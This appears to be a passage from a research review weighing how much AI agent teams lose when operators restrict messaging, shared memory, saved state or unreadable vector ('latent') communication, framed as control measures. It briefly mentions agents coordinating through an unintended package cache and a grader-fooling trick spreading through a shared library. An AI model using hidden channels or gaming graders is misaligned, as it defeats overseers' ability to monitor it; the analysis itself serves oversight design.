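Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit of adding agents fades once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. When one agent gets most tasks right, a group has less room to improve on it but still has the overhead of coordinating. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than that suggests. Each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so a low single-agent score will often fall below at least one of the four group scores by chance. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations. The term for fading gains was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after they accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

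If the threshold is real, it helps an operator decide when to use a group, but it is little help in deciding whether the group's members need to communicate. A single agent asked to build a browser would fail, so the whole job falls far below the 45% threshold. An agent asked to make a heading bold would nearly always succeed, and adding two more agents would only slow it down.

### Two agents changing the same code

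Most of those benchmark tasks are self-contained. In a browser, each agent's work has to fit with everyone else's, so messages might matter more. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same open-source program, each working on its own copy and seeing only its own assignment. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the correct solutions changed overlapping code.

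Letting agents message each other did not raise their success rate. GPT-5 agents completed 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 27.3% without messages and 25.9% with them. The average over five models was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts where both agents had changed the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without them, so removing the channel lowered it by 32% in relative terms. But when a merge failed, the researchers tried again and kept both agents' versions of the conflicting lines. This raised the success rate to about 26.7% both with and without messages, eliminating the advantage of messaging. A small model trained to resolve the remaining trivial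 conflicts added about one more percentage point to each rate.

The same limit reduced GPT-5's output by a third or not at all, depending on the merging software. This helps an operator who wants to close the channel, because adopting better merging software is much easier to accept than losing a third of the output.

It may also reflect how badly these agents communicated. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One option was supposed to treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default. The second agent reported the opposite default, and neither agent noticed.

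Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that ignored the other agent's clear explanation of what it was doing, 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised, and 26% to failures to pass on information or answer questions. This helps explain why the agents gained little from being able to message each other.

A single GPT-5 agent given both features succeeded on 48% of the tasks, while two agents that split the features and could communicate succeeded on 28%. Messages fell far short of making up for the loss from dividing the work, at least for features that changed about 50 lines each and fitted comfortably in one agent's context.

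Adding agents lowered success on 46 of the tasks, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. All these groups could send messages, so we can't tell from the decline how they would have done without messages. These 46 tasks were also unusually easy, since no model got above 28% with two agents on the full set.

Part of the decline may occur simply because more features have to work. Suppose each extra agent adds one feature, and each feature works with probability p, independently of the others. If the probability that two features both work, p², is 68.6%, then p is about 0.83. We would then expect 57% for three features and 47% for four, even if the added agents caused no extra trouble for one another. The actual results were 10 and 17 percentage points lower.

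A message can also simply tell an agent that it has a colleague, which an operator could do in the prompt instead. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) sets out a test that separates the effect of this knowledge from the effect of exchanging messages. It compares agents that don't know about each other, agents that know but can't message each other, and agents that can.

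### Building a game

The models in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and newer ones are better at combining their work. Anthropic set groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each group had 12 hours, with a forum and a code repository. In groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the main version of the code) but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of theirs.

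Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes largely because they worked on different files, and very little of each agent's files was written by other agents. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on the same files. An operator could get much of the separation seen with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview by assigning files in advance, and the agents would then have less to discuss.

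Every group had a forum, so the experiment can't show how much worse the agents would have done without one. A high merge rate is also a poor measure of output. All the games were bad. Players couldn't understand their interfaces, and the games ran at a speed that didn't suit people. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one agent chief executive, made little difference.

### When an agent needs what another knows

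Messages should matter most when one agent has a fact that another needs and can't find elsewhere. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four had in common favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

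Groups of four agents running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority, meaning at least three votes, in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36% of trials. Random voting would produce that majority 31% of the time, so most of those discussions achieved little or made the result worse. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

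The team did not test groups that voted without discussion. Such groups would probably do very badly, because the facts all members had in common pointed to the wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's similar test with a much weaker model, groups that voted without exchanging messages were almost never right. If Mythos 5 groups did nearly as badly without messages, they would lose nearly all their output on this task.

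This is close to a worst case, because the agents in the experiment had no other way to get the missing facts. In the browser job, an agent can usually learn how the font code works by reading it, but not why a colleague rejected a simpler design, unless the colleague wrote that down.

Messages also matter when agents have to do something together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents after removing their messages, their notes and their step-by-step reasoning, one at a time. Removing messages reduced coordination most, both for Google's Gemini and for its open model family, Gemma. The agents had used messages to decide what to do together, who should do it and when. Only removing reasoning reduced both coordination and ordinary progress in both models, so losing messages seems to have mostly harmed the parts of the task that needed more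 than one agent.

Better communication helps only up to a point, even on tasks designed for teams. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of long collaborative tasks, success rose from 52.0% to 60.0% when one agent could see every message and direct the team. The other 40% of tasks failed even though information flowed about as well as it could in a group. Much of the difficulty was in planning far ahead and allocating resources.

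A company that closed its message channels would therefore lose the most on jobs where agents must act together at a particular moment, or where one agent holds a necessary fact that nobody has recorded. It would lose little on many separate problems, such as searching different parts of a program for flaws, if it divided them up well. Building a browser involves both kinds of work. Two agents deciding how the layout engine should pass text to the font code need to discuss a lot, but once they have agreed, 50 agents can add support for 50 writing systems with little communication.

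### Whether abler models lose more

The split-information test is the best evidence that messages become more valuable as models improve. All the groups could send as many messages as they needed, but only Mythos 5 made good use of them, so a limit would have reduced the other models' performance only slightly.

Anthropic found something similar when some of the messages were false. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the two Sonnet models fell to about 62% while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, so a model gains more from an open channel if it can work out whom to believe.

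Kim and colleagues' results for individual models show the same pattern for software. Five of the models could fix at least 65% of the software bugs alone. With those models, three independent agents averaged 50% and decentralised groups 64%. Four weaker models fixed at most 50% alone, and with them independent agents averaged 38% and decentralised groups 31%. When the models are divided the same way for command-line tasks, decentralised groups score 1 point higher than independent agents with the stronger models and 7.5 points lower with the weaker ones. These results are only suggestive, because there were 20 tasks per model and the dividing line was drawn after the results were in.

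Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on the web research benchmark. Their independent agents averaged 37%, compared with 46% for decentralised groups and 47% for centralised ones. Cutting off messages would have lowered the newer models' scores by about 20%, compared with 35–40% for the older models. The newer models lost less because their independent agents had improved more than their communicating groups had.

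*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) offers one reason why messages might be less useful to more capable agents. In its experiments, groups of agents searched for a correct hypothesis and could tell each other what they had ruled out. Agents with more reasoning ability crowded onto the paths that looked most informative, so they explored fewer alternatives and had less to tell each other. Making their choices more random let them benefit more from communication. The agents also often failed to report negative results that could have saved others from trying the same thing.

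These results don't support a general rule that more capable models lose more when an operator cuts off their messages. The loss does seem to grow with ability on tasks where agents hold different information, because using another agent's information is a skill that most models lacked until recently. When agents start with the same information, a better model is more likely to manage alone. Anthropic's forecast of a growing benefit therefore depends partly on how much the agents' information diverges as they work. If each spends three weeks on its own part of the browser, they will hold very different information, and how much they lose without messages will depend on how much of it they leave where the others can find it.

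## How much shared memory and saved state add

Removing shared memory makes agents repeat each other's work during a job. Wiping their saved state after the job affects later jobs instead. If agents build a browser and their saved state is then wiped, the browser is unaffected, but when they later write an email program that has to display similar pages, they have no record of what they learned.

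Researchers have measured the effects of losing shared memory and of losing saved state, usually in separate experiments. The shared-memory experiments are small, most with two to four agents or teams, but some changed very little besides the shared store.

### Parallel teams with a common memory

*Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with and without a common memory. In both arrangements, three teams worked on the same question at the same time. Each team had an orchestrator that handed out subtasks, one after another, to agents that could browse the web, read files, or write and run code. The teams exchanged no messages, and a language model chose the final answer from their three answers. Because the number of teams was the same, the benefit of extra attempts isn't counted as a benefit of memory.

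The common memory worked as follows.

1. After each step, a language model summarised what the agent had done in 15 to 20 words.
2. A small controller model looked at the question, the summaries already in memory and the new step, and decided whether to keep the step.
3. If it said yes, the memory stored the summary together with the agent's full output.
4. Every orchestrator could see the list of summaries and open any entry it wanted.

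A team about to search for a train timetable could therefore see that another team had already found it.

Nobody could tell the controller in advance which steps were worth keeping, so it learned from results. The researchers ran each training question several times. A run earned a reward if its final answer was right, and more if the team that finished first was also right. Each decision to keep or discard a step then received a score:

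A = (R − μ) / σ + βu

Here R is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. The term u is 1 if a team later opened the entry and the run earned some reward, and 0 otherwise, and β scales this bonus. Training made high-scoring decisions more likely. A separate penalty on decisions to keep an entry made the controller less likely to keep everything.

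The researchers trained the controller on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a set of realistic web tasks. They tested it on 181 other AssistantBench tasks and on 165 questions from GAIA, which also require several steps and outside tools. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Model and benchmark | Score without memory | Score with memory | Output lost without memory | Time needed without memory |
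|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, AssistantBench | 24.0% | 26.7% | 10% | 1.57 times as long |
| GPT-5.1, GAIA | 47.9% | 49.1% | 2% | 1.29 times as long |
| Qwen3-32B, AssistantBench | 14.7% | 20.3% | 28% | 1.51 times as long |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 24.8% | 30.4% | 18% | 1.76 times as long |

With GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench, the memory cut the average time per task from 1,389 seconds to 882, a saving of 8.4 minutes, or 37%, although Fioresi and colleagues report 44.6% for the same figures.

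Without the memory, the stronger model mostly took longer. The memory raised its accuracy on GAIA by 1.2 percentage points, or two questions out of 165. The weaker model lost much more accuracy without it. The main results don't include token counts, so they don't show how much a company short of compute rather than time would lose. Each summary used about 750 tokens, but every search that a team avoided saved some.

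Some of the benefit may also have come from teams rereading their own work. On AssistantBench, 69% of the entries that teams opened were used by a team that hadn't written them. Only the team that wrote them used the other 31%, and a private notebook for each team would have kept those entries available. Fioresi and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't say how much of the gain private notebooks would have preserved.

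The controller kept about 85% of all steps. When the researchers stored every step instead, accuracy fell to 23.0% on AssistantBench and 44.2% on GAIA, below the scores of teams with no memory, though the teams still finished sooner than those without it. Having an ordinary language model choose what to keep gave 25.7% and 45.8%, which was better than no memory on one benchmark and worse on the other. Failed searches and half-written code seem to distract agents more than the useful entries help them.

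### A common log in place of a manager

On a long software job, agents can share working code as well as facts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system in which no agent is in charge. Agents take tasks from a common queue and post what they find to a common log. A post might report a fact with its evidence, an approach that failed, or the result of a finished task, and agents can attach files for others to copy. Each agent builds its own complete solution, borrowing parts from the others.

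On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that Kim and colleagues also used, four DeLM agents running Gemini 3 Flash solved 66.08% at $0.47 per task. AOrchestra, a system in which a main agent directs the others, solved 55.26% with the same model at $0.24 per task. Two DeLM agents solved 63.72%, also for $0.24. Most of the improvement over AOrchestra therefore cost nothing extra, while going from two agents to four added 2.4 points and nearly doubled the cost. Mao and colleagues also report a cost per submission, which divides the total by the number of agents because each submits a solution, but a company that needs one repair still has to pay for all the agents.

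Those scores compare two whole designs, which differ in more than the log. The researchers tested DeLM with one part removed at a time, which better shows how much shared memory adds. They ran two agents on ten long command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and measured speed relative to a single agent.

| Change to DeLM | Speed with GPT-6 Astra | Speed with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.02 |
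| No log, but agents can message each other directly | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Agents can post results only after finishing a subtask | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents can't see who is working on what | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Without the log, the pair could still exchange messages but took about 1.4 times as long with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and nearly twice as long with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Mao and colleagues think this is because direct messages don't build up into a record that an agent can return to or correct.

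The log mattered much less for accuracy than for speed. Removing it lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 3 points, from 85%, and Opus 5.5's by at most 3.3 points. The 85% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 13 points, so a drop of 3 could easily be chance. Without the log, the pair still scored about 10 points higher than a single GPT-6 Astra agent. Closing the shared memory would have removed most of this small workforce's speed-up but little of its accuracy, much as it did for GPT-5.1 in the test by Fioresi and colleagues.

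The other two rows matter to an operator who wants to restrict sharing without ending it. Under the rule in the third row, an agent that needed another agent's work had to wait for the finished version, and the pair was no faster than one agent. In one of the full system's runs, an agent posted a program for matching customer records before tuning the settings, so its colleague could start the next stage with real data. A single handoff at the end of each task, as in Cursor's design, prevents this early sharing. Cursor partly avoids the problem by having a planner separate the tasks before workers receive them, which may not be possible for ten hard command-line problems.

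Agents that couldn't see each other's assignments did worst, and were slower than a single agent. They often chose overlapping work and discovered the duplication only after they had spent time on it. A list of who is doing what takes up very little space, so a company that closed every other part of its shared memory would probably want to keep that list or have a scheduler assign the work instead.

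#### What complete isolation would cost

Mao and colleagues didn't run independent agents, but their results allow a rough estimate. Because they score each agent's solution separately, two agents with no contact should on average score the same as one agent working alone. On the command-line tasks, a single GPT-6 Astra agent scored 71.67% and the pair that shared scored 85%, so isolation would reduce output by 16%. For Opus 5.5 the reduction would be 12%. On ten long programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, the same calculation gives reductions of 10% and 19%.

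Isolation would also be more expensive, because each isolated agent has to do the whole job, while agents that share can divide it. Two separate GPT-6 Astra agents would cost about $18.02 per command-line task, compared with $13.65 for the pair that shared. With Opus 5.5, the figures are $40.62 and $17.91.

These losses are probably near the top of the range for groups of two. The researchers chose tasks that took a single agent a long time, and they say that on short tasks an agent often finishes before coordination can help. An operator could also test both isolated solutions and keep the better one, which would recover some of the lost accuracy but none of the money.

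Another DeLM experiment looks more like the browser job. Agents received a finished program and its documentation and had two hours to write their own version from scratch. Working alone, Opus 5.5 passed 34% of the tests for a code-indexing tool called ctags. Two DeLM agents passed 41% and four passed 53%. For the document converter pandoc, the figures were 30%, 38% and 50%. Four agents working for two hours have far more compute than one, so the experiment shows that a group with shared memory can use the extra compute. It doesn't measure what the group would lose if it couldn't share.

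### A store that agents don't consult

Shared memory is useful only if agents write to it and read it at the right time. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested this with groups of four agents, two of which each held half of a calculation. In one group, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second the digits of 659838. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, but neither could see the other's number. The other two agents had unrelated arithmetic to do. All four could use the same store, but the instructions described it as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

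With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 groups. They saved their own half, looked in the store again, found the other half and multiplied. The researchers then deleted one clause from the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting", and success fell to 1 group in 50. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, saw the number of successful groups fall from 47 to 0.

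The behavior recorded in the agents' logs explains most of this. Every agent looked in the store at its first step, when the store was empty. With the clause, 99 of 100 agents looked again after their partner had saved something, compared with none without it. The agents also saved less without the clause, with at least one of the pair writing in the store in only 28 groups, compared with all 50 when the clause was included.

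Giving each agent a private store reduced success to zero in both versions of the experiment, so deleting one clause reduced it about as much as removing the shared memory. Neither figure measures what an ordinary job would lose, because the researchers designed the task so that no agent could finish it alone, and a company that set up a shared store would presumably tell its agents about it. But when a study finds little benefit from shared memory, its agents may have checked the memory once, too early, and never gone back. Mao and colleagues avoided this by telling agents to read the log at the start, before each new subproblem, before assembling their solution and before submitting.

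Claude Sonnet 5 failed for a different reason. Its agents rarely saved their half of the calculation, so their partners usually had nothing to find. Pairs succeeded in none of 50 groups in one version and one of 50 in the other. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, those counts rose to 48 and 50, which shows that the agents could use shared memory when it held what they needed.

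The experiment also shows how an operator could let agents share memory by accident. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had found each other through a package cache, a store of downloaded software that nobody had intended for messages. An operator who wants to prevent shared memory also has to find stores like that.

### Notes from one task to the next

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, provide the clearest comparison of agents that keep memory from one task to the next with agents that don't. They gave agents a long series of tasks, one at a time. Some agents started each task afresh, while others had a memory that began empty and grew. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then wrote short lessons from successes and failures, and before each new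 task it gave the agent the lessons that seemed most relevant.

On WebArena, which sets tasks on shopping, forum and code-hosting sites, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wiping the agents' memory after every task would therefore have reduced the number of tasks they completed by 10% to 17%. On SWE-bench Verified, memory raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro, so wiping it would have reduced the number of completed tasks by 12% with Flash and 6% with Pro.

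Agents with memory also took fewer steps. Flash averaged 8.3 steps on WebArena with memory and 9.7 without it, and 27.5 rather than 30.3 on the software bugs. These counts include only the agent's own actions, not the model calls that judged each task and wrote the lessons, so the saving in compute must be smaller than the saving in steps, and there may be none.

Extra attempts did not make up for the lost notes. In a single attempt at the shopping tasks, Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with it. Taking the best of five attempts without memory raised the success rate only to 42.2%. For this model, a company that wiped its agents' memory after each task could not have recovered the lost output by running them five times as often.

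These models date from 2025. In both sets of tasks, the stronger Gemini model lost a smaller share of its output than the weaker one. This is some evidence against the prediction that wiping agents' memory will reduce their output more as they improve. The evidence is weak because the web tasks took about ten steps each, so the agents had little to remember.

#### Learning from other people's agents

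In a large organisation, an agent's own notes cover only a fraction of what the workforce has done. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that serve different people benefit from each other's experience. In their system, ShareMem, each agent keeps private notes on its user's preferences and how to do particular tasks. A common store holds general lessons from all the agents, with personal details removed. An agent might learn from the store to check which naming convention a user prefers, then look up that preference in its own notes.

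The table shows the results for Qwen 3.6-27B, one of the four models tested. The last two columns, calculated from the scores, give the loss relative to agents with both private notes and shared lessons.

| Task | No saved state | Private notes only | Private notes and shared lessons | Lost without shared lessons | Lost without any saved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 9% | 22% |
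| Personal assistance (VitaBench 2.0) | 7.0% | 26.9% | 29.1% | 7% | 76% |
| Coding over several sessions (MemoryCode) | 2.6% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 4% | 96% |

The two very large losses come mainly from forgetting what the user wanted. MemoryCode checks whether a program follows rules that the user gave in earlier sessions, and an agent with no record of those sessions cannot know them. Notes on preferences alone raised the score from 2.6% to 59.8%. An operator could avoid most of that loss by including the rules in every assignment. On the browser job, they would be in the specification.

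Shared lessons added much less. Across all four models, they raised scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points on the website tasks, 1.3 to 2.5 on personal assistance and 0.2 to 2.9 on coding. The website test is easier than real browsing because it uses recorded pages and checks one step at a time.

Shared lessons helped an agent less when its own notes already covered the website it had to use. Hu and colleagues divided the same website tasks and demonstrations among 20 simulated users in different ways. When an agent's notes contained nothing about the website, shared lessons raised its score by 4.10 points. When its notes covered the website about half the time, the gain was 1.30 points. With almost complete coverage, sharing lowered the score by 0.13 points, which is effectively no change.

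This suggests a limit that would hinder the agents less than a complete wipe. The company could keep separate notes for each part of the browser and give the font notes only to agents that work on fonts. Agents are copies, so a new one can pick up the notes where the last one stopped. If the notes covered nearly everything that came up in that part of the browser, the agents would lose little by not seeing the rest. The advantage over a complete wipe would be smaller for work that crosses several parts, or for a job that nobody has done before, where the only useful experience may be in someone else's notes. Agents working on the same part would also still have plenty of persistent state they could use to coordinate over several jobs.

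### Errors that stay in the store

A store also keeps mistakes. If an agent misreads a web standard and saves its misreading as a note, other agents that would have read the standard correctly may trust the note instead. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a trick for fooling the grader spread this way through a shared library.

Whether bad entries make memory less useful seems to depend on how the system writes them. Ouyang and colleagues compared their method with Agent Workflow Memory, which saves routines from successful tasks. When they added failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, which was still better than the 39.0% achieved with no memory. Their own method, which is designed to draw warnings from failures, improved from 46.5% to 49.7% when failed attempts were included. But over all the WebArena tasks with Claude 3.7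 Sonnet, agents using Agent Workflow Memory succeeded slightly less often than agents with no memory (40.8% compared with 41.7%) and took more steps, so wiping their memory would not have hurt their performance.

Lessons can be useful even if they aren't entirely reliable. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so the system must have recorded many failures as successes. When the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the results hardly changed.

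Sharing can make poor evidence more harmful. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations behind their agents' lessons with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, agents with shared lessons lost 5.90 points and agents with only private notes lost 1.53. This doesn't prove that private notes are more robust to poor evidence. In that test they came from other websites, while the shared lessons usually concerned the site the agent was using, so the private notes had less effect whether they were right or wrong.

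Correct information can also mislead an agent if it is about a different user. Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, labelled by source, and told them not to apply these to the current user. On the coding tasks, Gemma 4's score fell from 56.2% with only private notes to 50.1% with the shared preferences, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 68.1% to 63.0%. Qwen's rose by about a point. In the failed outputs, the researchers found agents following other users' preferences despite the labels.

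Errors spread during a job as well. On the command-line tasks, four DeLM agents were 3 to 4 points less accurate than two. Mao and colleagues explain that with four agents, each builds less of its own solution, so a defect in one shared part can end up in several submissions. An agent that finds a fault posts a warning in the log, which stays open until resolved, and every agent is supposed to check for relevant warnings before it submits. In 80% of runs, agents picked up corrections by copying a newer version of a file they had already borrowed. Four agents still scored higher than one working alone, so the shared defects reduced the benefit of sharing but did not cancel it.

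Agents can also overwrite each other's notes without making any mistake in their work. In one version of the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents running GPT-5 nano saved intermediate results under names like "calc" and "temp". Several agents chose the same name, and each new value replaced the last. Agents read another agent's value 76 times, and in 61 of those cases the reader had saved its own value under that name and got back a different one. A separate folder for each agent would have prevented this while leaving every note readable.

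Operators can also prune a store instead of wiping it. In ShareMem, a model can replace or delete old lessons as well as add new ones. Hu and colleagues compared this with a store that only grew, using three sets of coding conversations. The growing store reached 462 to 493 entries, while the edited one held 40, 17 and 1. Agents using the edited store still scored higher on all three sets, by 1.2 to 6.6 points. An agent could retrieve only five entries at a time, and the researchers suspect that near-duplicates crowded out better advice in the larger store. The two versions also wrote their lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

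A company that wanted to store less information for safety reasons could therefore start by strictly limiting what enters the memory and how long it stays, and might get more work done as a result. An overnight wipe removes good notes along with bad ones, and the tests by Ouyang and colleagues suggest that agents do somewhat worse without them even when many of the notes are unreliable. None of the experiments had 1,000 agents adding to a store for weeks. Mistakes would accumulate much faster on the browser job than in any of these experiments, but the agents would also have thousands of test pages to help find them.

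## What is lost when agents may exchange only text

The agents in these experiments wrote their messages and notes in human-readable text. Internally, a language model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers before choosing the next token. Agents could send each other these vectors instead of text, which is called latent communication. People can't read the vectors directly, so an operator who relies on reading messages would have to forbid latent communication and accept the loss of usefulness.

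### How much a token can carry

A token is a choice from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V entries, one token carries at most log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, that is

log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits

The vector from which the model chooses that token is much larger. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, it contains 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 81,920 bits, nearly 5,000 times as many as the token. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes text as "a lossy compression" of an agent's internal state.

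That ratio overstates the useful difference, because a model doesn't use every bit. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that expressing one vector without losing anything would take 236 tokens for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 471 for the one with 14 billion. These figures match a count in which each number in the vector takes one of only three values, so they depend heavily on how many values each number is assumed to take.

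Another agent seldom needs everything a vector could hold. When the agent in charge of the browser's layout engine renames a function, it can give the old and new names in a dozen tokens, and a vector of 5,120 numbers would add nothing useful. Copies of a model also compute the same vectors from the same text. Zou, Qiu and colleagues prove that an agent gives the same output whether it receives another agent's vectors or takes in that agent's inputs and outputs directly. Vectors therefore help most when the sender has worked out something that would take a long time to write down.

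In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of vectors that each agent generated before passing them on. Groups of three small models averaged 60.9% on three benchmarks with no vectors, 64.5% with 80 and 64.6% with 128. Increasing the number from 80 to 128 meant that each message could carry much more information, but it barely raised the average score.

### Ways to pass vectors

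When a model reads a text, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores them in the KV cache for later use. LatentMAS, the system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues built, passes the whole cache from one agent to the next.

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its final vector back in as the next input. It does this up to 80 times, and each repetition adds to its cache.
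3. The system places this cache in front of the second agent's own, and the second agent carries on from there.
4. Only the last agent writes an answer in words.

A final vector doesn't look like an ordinary input, so the system first converts it:

e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ Wₒᵤₜ⁺ Wᵢₙ

Here h is the final vector and e is the new input. The matrix Wᵢₙ turns tokens into input vectors, Wₒᵤₜ turns final vectors into scores for each token, and the plus sign marks an approximate inverse. The method needs no training, but the agents' layers must match, as they do in copies of one model.

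Different models need a translator to share their caches. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had two models read the same question and trained a network to merge their caches. The network adds a correction to the receiving model's cache, and a learned switch in each layer turns this correction on or off. Average accuracy was 44.9% when the researchers merged the caches, but only 20.7% when they replaced the receiver's cache with a translated version of the other model's.

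RecursiveMAS, the system by Zou, Pan and colleagues, sends only final-layer vectors. A small trained link converts them for the next model:

R(h) = W₃h + W₂σ(W₁h)

The first term converts the sender's vector to the receiver's format, and the second, in which σ is a simple non-linear function, adds a learned adjustment for any remaining difference. A planner passes its vectors to a critic, which passes its own to a solver. The solver then passes its vectors back to the planner for another round.

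A message can also combine vectors with words. In *HyLaT* (2026), by Mou, Wang and colleagues, each message consists of six vectors that carry the explanation, followed by a short text with the answer. Training first teaches one model to write such messages, using a full written explanation as a guide. It then teaches copies of the model to read each other's messages.

Sending vectors can use far more bandwidth than sending text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists the two that send whole caches as using the most bandwidth. In a model with 40 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes about 1.6 gigabytes, while the text would take about 50 kilobytes. A company could hardly send every agent's cache to 1,000 others, although it could easily send six vectors.

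### Accuracy and cost in the tests

All four systems have been compared with agents that exchange text. In the table, exchanging only text is the restriction, and the "output lost" column is calculated from the published scores or gains.

| System | Model size in main tests (parameters) | Output lost with text | Time needed with text | Tokens saved by using vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 3–14 billion | 3–4% | 4–4.3 times as long | 71–84% |
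| Cache-to-Cache | 0.5–4 billion | 6–11% | 1.5–14.4 times as long | 87% in one pairing |
| RecursiveMAS | 1–4 billion | 6–13% | 1.2–2.4 times as long | 35–76% |
| HyLaT | 1 billion | None (1% gained) | 3.7 times as long | 86% |

The losses in accuracy are small, and some of them probably have little to do with text. Compared with the same agents using text, LatentMAS improved accuracy by a relative 2.8% when the agents worked in a chain and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. Its headline gain of 14.6% is over a single agent. In the 24 published comparisons of chains of Qwen3 agents, the average difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and text did as well or better in six.

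The Cache-to-Cache result is hard to interpret because the agents that used text had no training comparable to that of the agents that shared a cache. The receiving model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 37% alone, 42.6% with text from a second model and 48% with that model's cache. But when Fu and colleagues connected the small model to a copy of itself, which had no new knowledge to add, it still scored 46.4%. Most of the gain over the small model alone therefore came from the trained network and the extra computation.

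RecursiveMAS beat its text version by 3.4 points after one round and 7.2 after three. Zou, Pan and colleagues say they gave the methods they compared similar training budgets, so this comparison looks like better evidence. However, the text group averaged 68.3% on six benchmarks, below the 68.6% that a single agent achieved after ordinary training. These small models may have been bad at using each other's text. The average also includes two mathematics exams with only 30 questions each, where a model got credit for a question if any of ten attempts was right. Without those exams, the gain after three rounds falls to 5.3 points.

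The fairest comparison of accuracy comes from HyLaT, because Mou and colleagues trained a text-only version on the same data. Three agents discussed each question over two rounds. Across eight sets of questions, the text-only version averaged 58.4%, HyLaT averaged 57.8%, and a version that used only vectors until the final round averaged 56.2%. Mou and colleagues also adapted LatentMAS to this kind of discussion, and it did worse than a single agent. They warn that the adaptation may have disadvantaged LatentMAS, which passes work along a chain and was not built for conversation.

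The savings in time are larger and appear in every test. Writing is slow because a model produces one token at a time, whereas it can read many at once. In one Cache-to-Cache pairing, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the receiver took 32 to read it along with the question. Merging the caches took 90. (The pairing in which text took 14.4 times as long involved a sender that ignored instructions and wrote far too much.)

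Agents can also use the time they save to improve accuracy. Three rounds of RecursiveMAS took about 8% longer in total than one round in text, and its accuracy was 6.2 points higher. Running more rounds in text could not have closed that gap, because the text group got slightly worse with each extra round.

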